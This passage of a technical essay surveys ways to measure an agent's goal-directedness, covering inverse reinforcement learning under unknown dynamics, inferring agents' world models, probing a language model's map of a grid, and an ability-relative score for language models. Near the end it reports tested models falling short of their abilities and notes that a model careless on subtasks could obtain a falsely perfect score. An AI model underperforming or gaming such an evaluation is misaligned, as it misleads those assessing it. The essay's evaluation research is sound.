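A neural network trained on the record would still predict the effect of "left", and the score would look as precise as any other. The prediction might be good. If "left" moves the agent one square left everywhere else on a map, it probably does so here. But the score would depend on that assumption rather than on a record of what "left" does here.

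The problem is worse if the agent always takes the same action in a given state. The observer can then suppose that every action the agent never took there has exactly the same effect as the one it did take, which would make MEG 0 for every reward over states. Without some assumption about the dynamics, the observer can't conclude from such an agent's behavior that it is goal-directed at all.

### A range of scores

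Researchers who infer rewards have faced the same difficulty. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, start from the *feasible set*, which contains every reward under which the observed agent is optimal. This set depends on the dynamics, and records determine the dynamics only for the actions they contain. Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute a smaller set, containing the rewards that make the agent optimal under all dynamics consistent with the records, and a larger set, containing those that do so under at least one. They prove that no tighter sets can be learned from the same records.

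Even a reward in the smaller set may get a low score. For the agent that always goes right and then up, a reward of 1 at G is in that set, because no policy could earn more than 1, wherever the other turns lead. We can be sure that the agent is optimal for G, but because there may be hidden passages, its score could be anywhere from 0 to 1.39.

None of this work computes a range of goal-directedness scores, but its approach suggests a way to construct one. To test whether a reward belongs to either set, Lazzati and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest values that any consistent dynamics allow. One can do the same with the soft value recursion. For an action in the records, average over the next states as usual. For an untried action, use the next state with the highest soft value in one calculation and the lowest in another. This gives an upper value V_1⁺ and a lower value V_1⁻ for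 each β. If the agent's average reward is u, then

lowest score = max_β [β u − V_1⁺(β)] + T ln n

highest score = max_β [β u − V_1⁻(β)] + T ln n

For the agent that never goes left, u is 0.9. The lowest score is 0.07, at β = 1.10, and the highest is 0.95, at β = 3.30. These match the extremes of the table. In longer problems the range always contains the true score, but it may be wider than necessary because the recursion lets an untried action lead to different places at different times.

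The observer still has to specify which states are possible. If "left" might lead to a state worth 1.3, compared with 1 for G, the lowest score drops to exactly 0, because an agent choosing at random would also average 0.9.

Actions that the agent has tried only a few times need similar treatment. If it has gone down ten times and missed G every time, the chance that "down" reaches G could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lazzati and colleagues' second algorithm handles this by considering every set of probabilities within such limits. With high probability, its smaller set contains only feasible rewards and its larger set contains all of them. The same method would widen the range of scores to allow for limited data.

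Reporting the range seems more honest than reporting an average, because the average depends on how likely we assume each possible dynamics to be. If each of the two actions after "left" independently has an even chance of reaching G, the average score is 0.44. If the chance is one in ten, it is 0.84. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ran into a related problem when averaging over feasible rewards. Even giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before any behaviour is observed. They derive weights that avoid this for rewards, and an average over dynamics would need a similar justification.

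A wide range is also useful because it shows the observer what to find out. At the junction, two trial runs to the left would narrow the range to a single number.

### How many records, and from where?

Lazzati and colleagues also bound the number of runs needed to estimate their two sets. The bound grows as the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error quadruples it. Doubling the length of each run can multiply the bound by sixteen. The permitted error is in the sets of rewards, so the theorem doesn't directly limit the error in a score, which the search over β can magnify.

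More varied demonstrators help to narrow down the reward as well as the dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations from several imperfect agents that share a goal. The observer sets a limit on how far from optimal each agent could be, and the method keeps only the rewards consistent with all the limits. Adding an agent never enlarges this set of rewards. With enough coverage, the set can come close to the one a perfect agent would give, even if none of the demonstrators is nearly optimal. In a gridworld and in fine-tuning a language model, the method did better than the alternatives tested.

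This method requires the observer to know roughly how competent each demonstrator is, which is much of what MEG is supposed to measure, so it can't score an unfamiliar agent. The agents must also share a goal. If their goals differ, the observer can still use all their records to fit one model of the dynamics, but must search for each agent's reward separately.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose which environments to watch the agent in. In a laboratory, for example, changing the friction of a surface may be cheap, while having a skilled operator repeat a task may be expensive. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment expected to give the most information about the parts of the reward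 that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour across the whole collection. The observer learns nothing from an environment where the agent's choices make no difference, like the corridor with hidden passages, so the algorithm would have no reason to return to it.

The loss from planning with the inferred reward provably shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally good reward.

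Choosing environments this way could help separate goals that earn the same score in any one environment, such as wanting cheese and wanting to be on the left. It wouldn't help an observer who doesn't know the dynamics, because the algorithm needs a model of every environment on the list. The algorithm also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the agent is soft-optimal with a known β. Villin and colleagues extend the results to agents that break the last assumption, but this adds an error proportional to how far the agent falls short of optimal, which could be large for a clumsy or aimless agent.

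Their guarantee is close to what a score requires, but it bounds the KL divergence in the wrong direction. For soft-optimal policies, the loss they bound is proportional to KL(forecast ‖ agent), averaged over the states that the *forecast* would visit. MEG is reduced by KL(agent ‖ forecast), averaged over the states that the *agent* visits. Suppose an agent takes some action 1% of the time and the forecast gives it a probability of one in a million. The first divergence is 0.01 nats, but the second is 0.08. A reward that is nearly good enough for planning can therefore be a noticeably worse predictor of what the agent does.

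## Should the score use the agent's own picture of its environment?

One of the junction agents always turns left at A and then acts at random. It never reaches G, and for a reward at G it scores only 0.29, all of it for avoiding the goal. Suppose this agent wants to reach G, but its map has the two turns at A swapped. It turns left expecting to arrive at B, finds itself at H, and has no reason to prefer either action there. Here the agent has the faulty map and the observer has the correct one, the reverse of the earlier example with swapped turns.

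If the observer plans with the agent's map instead, a reward at G predicts the left turn perfectly, and the score rises from 0.29 to 0.69. It can't go higher because the agent chooses at random at H.

MacDermott and colleagues define MEG using the environment's true dynamics, so an agent that plans well from an incorrect model of those dynamics can appear aimless, or even appear to avoid its goal.

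### When a false map predicts better

People often make mistakes of this kind. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. Someone who underestimates inertia while steering a spacecraft will keep braking too late. If a soft-optimal forecast is based on real physics, it can only account for the late braking as noise, so β has to fall, and the forecast gets worse everywhere else too. β can stay high if the forecast is based on the physics the pilot believes in.

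Reddy and colleagues watch a person do tasks whose rewards the researchers know. They assume the person is soft-optimal under some internal model of the environment's dynamics, and search for the model that makes the observed actions most probable.

Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, and the recovered dynamics explained their actions better than the real dynamics did. In a simulated gridworld with misguided users, maximum causal entropy IRL learned the wrong rewards when planning with the real dynamics but accurate ones when planning with the recovered dynamics.

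### Any habit fits some delusion

The left-turning agent also scores 0.69 with the correct map and a reward at H. Either it wants H and knows the way, or it wants G and has the turns mixed up. Both explanations predict its actions equally well, so the score does not distinguish between them.

If the observer can pick any map for the agent, a fixed reward can explain almost any behavior. The clockwork toy that always rolls left scores 0 for cheese. But if the observer assumes the toy "believes" the cheese is always on the left, a reward for cheese predicts its movement perfectly, and it scores 0.69.

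The same trick works for less regular habits. With rewards of +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, the forecast odds of stepping left in the corridor are

exp(2β(p_left − p_right)) to 1

where p_left and p_right are the chances of getting the cheese that the observer attributes to the mouse's beliefs. By choosing these two chances separately for each state, the observer can match any policy, or come as close as one likes if the policy is deterministic. The score then measures only how predictable the mouse is, just as it did when the observer could reward the actions themselves.

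Reddy and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. If they observed only one task, the fitted dynamics might predict that every action leads to the best next state for that task. One remedy was to use several tasks with different rewards, because the same beliefs then have to account for the user's behavior in all of them. Another was to assume that the user may confuse the effects of real actions but does not imagine impossible effects. A user could then think that "left" does what "right" really does, but not that "left" teleports the spacecraft to the flags. The researchers found that learning the correct dynamics was usually too difficult if the rewards were also unknown.

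Wu and Schrater (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, inferred the reward and the internal model together by searching over a set of task-relevant parameters. They recovered both for simulated agents foraging under wrong assumptions. However, those agents were designed to be rational, and we can't assume an agent is rational when measuring its goal-directedness.

Using the agent's beliefs therefore makes sense only if the observer can learn them from something other than the behaviour being scored.

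### Reading a map by setting goals

One way to do this is to give the agent many different goals and watch how its behaviour changes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a policy competent at enough multi-step goals determines an approximate model of its environment. Their method infers a model from a policy and its goals, whereas IRL infers a goal from a policy and a model, and planning computes a policy from a model and a goal.

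A goal consists of one or more sequences of instructions, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. Each instruction is to be in certain states, or take certain actions, now, next or eventually. The goal's *depth* is the number of instructions in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

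Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that a step left from the middle works 90% of the time, and the mouse can always walk back and try again. The observer wants to recover the 90% from the mouse's choices, so it asks the mouse to step left from the middle ten times and offers it two ways to succeed. The mouse can reach the left square on at most r of those steps, or on more than r. Each option must begin with a different action, so the mouse's first move reveals its choice.

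| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | More than r |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | More than r |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most r |

The mouse can't affect how often it slips, so it can only pick the more likely option. It switches when r goes from 8 to 9, which shows that the median number of successes is 9 out of 10, so the estimate is 0.9. Repeating this for every state, action and next state fills in the whole map.

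For a true probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each trial uses two instructions and the opening action uses one, so a goal with 100 trials has a depth of 201. For p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.032. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could (δ = 0.9), the error is still at most 0.095.

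The bound is less useful for rare outcomes. If p = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the error could be 0.0033, more than three times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent without knowing about rare events. But MEG can jump from 0 to its maximum when a model is off by only 0.001.

The theorem assumes finitely many states, fixed dynamics, and a path from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and acts deterministically. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so no useful limit on the failure rate held for every goal. The method still recovered the dynamics with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

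Goals about only the next state are not enough. If the observer asks the agent with the swapped map to be at B on the next step, it turns left. This shows that it thinks left is more likely to lead to B, but not by how much, since it would also turn left if it thought the chances were 51% and 49%. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent reveals no useful limits on any transition probability if it pursues only such immediate goals.

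### Whose map is it?

The theorem recovers the *true* dynamics because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. For such an agent, the observer might as well use the real dynamics. The choice is harder when an agent fails because its model of the environment is wrong.

Richens and colleagues describe a variant for these cases. If the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same questions recover that model, with the same limit on the error. But this assumes that the agent has a model and pursues every goal competently according to it, which is roughly what a goal-directedness score is meant to test. The observer can at least check whether the agent's choices are consistent. As r rises, an agent with a stable model should switch options once, while one without a model might switch back and forth.

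Richens and colleagues also warn that beliefs can fit an agent's behavior even if the agent has learned nothing about its environment. Representation theorems, which derive beliefs and desires from choices, may assign a specific world model and reward to a policy that acts completely at random.

### Coin-tossers and blindfolded mice

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. One change allows the agent to choose its actions at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet nothing can be learned about the environment from its choices. In the example with 100 trials, p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, allowing randomness raises the limit on the error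 from 0.032 to 0.054.

The result also holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or nothing at all. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive. The result still holds because the goals refer to the hidden states and have no deadline. A blindfolded mouse that wanders at random will eventually step left from the middle as often as the goal requires. How often it slips is random, and it could achieve the goal without finding out. Its only real decision is the first one, and to get that right it has to know the odds of slipping.

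If the goals referred only to what the mouse observes, the mouse could act optimally without knowing the hidden dynamics. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if success counted for less the longer it took. So the extension does not show that an ordinary agent that sees only part of its environment must have an accurate model of the rest.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent that sees the whole state. The observer can ask the mouse for either a run of successful steps to the left or a slip on the first step. With p = 0.9, the chance of a slip is 0.1, the chance of 21 successes in a row is 0.109, and the chance of 22 is 0.098. The best mouse therefore chooses the run of 21 over the slip, but not the run of 22. Those two choices alone show that p is between 0.897 and 0.901.

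### What a fixed policy gives away

All of these methods require an agent that accepts goals, because the observer changes the goal and watches how the first action changes. They don't work on a mouse that only ever looks for cheese, the clockwork toy, or a trained CliffWorld policy, since the observer can't give any of them a different goal.

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much information a single fixed policy gives about the environment's dynamics. If an environment has S states and A actions, and all possible dynamics are treated as equally likely at the start, learning which deterministic policy is optimal for a given reward over states provides exactly S log₂ A bits.

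For a grid of 40 cells with 4 actions, the policy takes 80 bits to write out. The dynamics have 6,240 free probabilities, so the policy supplies at most one bit for every 78 of them. Using this information also requires knowing the reward, which unknown-reward MEG is meant to find.

### Two beliefs behind one record

Suppose the agent's beliefs about its usual surroundings are exactly right. They may still not determine what it would do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how patients respond to each. It might understand the reasons for those responses in either of two ways, which disagree about patients who also take a drug that controls their blood pressure:

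| | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing records, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the extra drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the extra drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models match the records perfectly, including the relationship between blood pressure and recovery. An observer with only the records can't tell which treatment the system would choose for the new patients. If the system always chose treatment 0, its signed MEG score for recovery would be 0.69 under the second model and −0.69 under the first.

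Bellot and colleagues calculate what the records do rule out. The system's *preference gap* is the recovery rate it expects with treatment 1 minus the rate it expects with treatment 0. For patients on the extra drug, the gap must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, so either treatment could look better to the system. In other examples the range is narrow enough to rule out a decision, especially if the new condition was already common in the records. Records from several environments can narrow the range further. But if the observer knows only that something will change, not how, the records don't rule anything out.

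These results assume that the observer can record the outcome the system is trying to maximise. If its real goal could be anything, its behaviour in one setting doesn't limit what it might choose in another. A partial link between the goal and the recorded outcome helps. If at least 90% of recoveries also count as successes by the system's own measure, the range widens only slightly, to between −0.64 and 0.82. The observer has to assume this link, because the records of recovery don't establish it.

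### Decoding the map from inside

MacDermott and colleagues suggested in 2024 that reverse-engineering a neural network might reveal its goals more reliably than watching its behavior, but they thought the methods were still at an early stage. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes a similar approach to beliefs. The researchers studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through square grids 7 to 15 cells wide. The model read the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. Scoring its moves on the grid avoids the trivial fit that comes from rewarding a language model's own text.

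The researchers compared each move with the shortest paths to the goal. The model did worse on larger grids and grids with more walls. Every move was optimal in grids with no walls, but only 67% were in the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than being biased toward a particular direction.

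In one test, the model had to collect a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, so the key served no purpose. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. It may have falsely believed that the key was useful, or it may have had a second goal of collecting keys. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which fits either explanation.

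To find out what the model believed about the grid, they trained a small neural network, called a *probe*, to read the map from the model's internal activations. Given the activations and a cell's coordinates, the probe had to say whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. It was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions, but it often missed walls. They then worked out the best moves on the decoded map:

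| Side of grid | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, including 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

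That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. When the goal lies diagonally across open ground, two of the four moves are optimal, so a random move would be right half the time. The decoded map also explained the model's moves slightly less well than the true grid did, at every size. The researchers attribute this to using only the most likely position for the agent and for the goal. When they considered several likely positions, agreement was higher than with the true grid, but more candidates also give each move more chances to fit.

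A decoded map has a great advantage over a fitted one because nobody chose it to make the model's moves look sensible. But the researchers trained the probe to reproduce the true grid, so an error in the decoded map could come from the probe rather than the model. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Altering the activations at a single layer, at the positions where the probe read them, did not change the model's behaviour. Its moves changed only when the researchers intervened in all layers at once and at other positions in the text.

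Nobody has yet computed MEG on such a map. An observer could run the soft value recursion on both the decoded map and the true grid, then compare how well the two forecasts match the agent's moves in new runs.

### Scoring against ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* avoids the need to know the agent's beliefs. It asks how much of its ability a model uses on a task. If R is the total reward, the score is

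GD = (model's average R − random average R) / (best average R with the model's capabilities − random average R)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

They tested this in Blocksworld, a simulated world in which a model stacks blocks. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. The model didn't know the blocks' heights but could measure each one as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. The researchers separately had the model estimate a single block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks it thought were tallest. If that builder's towers averaged 17 cm, randomly chosen ones 15 cm and the model's 16.2 cm, the model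 would score 0.6.

A mouse shows how this differs from MEG. Suppose it always steps towards the smell of cheese, but its nose is right only 80% of the time:

| Measure | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| MEG, using the cheese's true position | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| MEG, using what the mouse smells | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GD, given the mouse's sense of smell | 1 | 1 |

In MEG, β has to account for every kind of failure, whether from poor perception, bad planning or lack of effort. GD replaces the soft-optimal policies with an estimate of what this agent could achieve, so it doesn't penalise false beliefs that the agent can't correct. Computing GD doesn't require planning over a table of dynamics, but researchers have to run the tasks and simulate a fully committed agent.

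In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now well behind the best. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even these two seemed to fall somewhat short when gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took no more.

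High ability didn't guarantee a high score. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to raise its performance to the level of its estimated ability.

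The method relies on models trying hard at the small tasks. A model that was as careless in measuring a single block as in building the tower would appear to be bad at measuring, and could then get a perfect score for careless work on the tower. The method also requires tasks that divide naturally into parts, and the model has to understand how the parts fit together.

Most importantly, the observer has to supply the goal. GD measures only how fully a model pursues the task in its prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity, and this would count as a lack of goal-directedness under GD.
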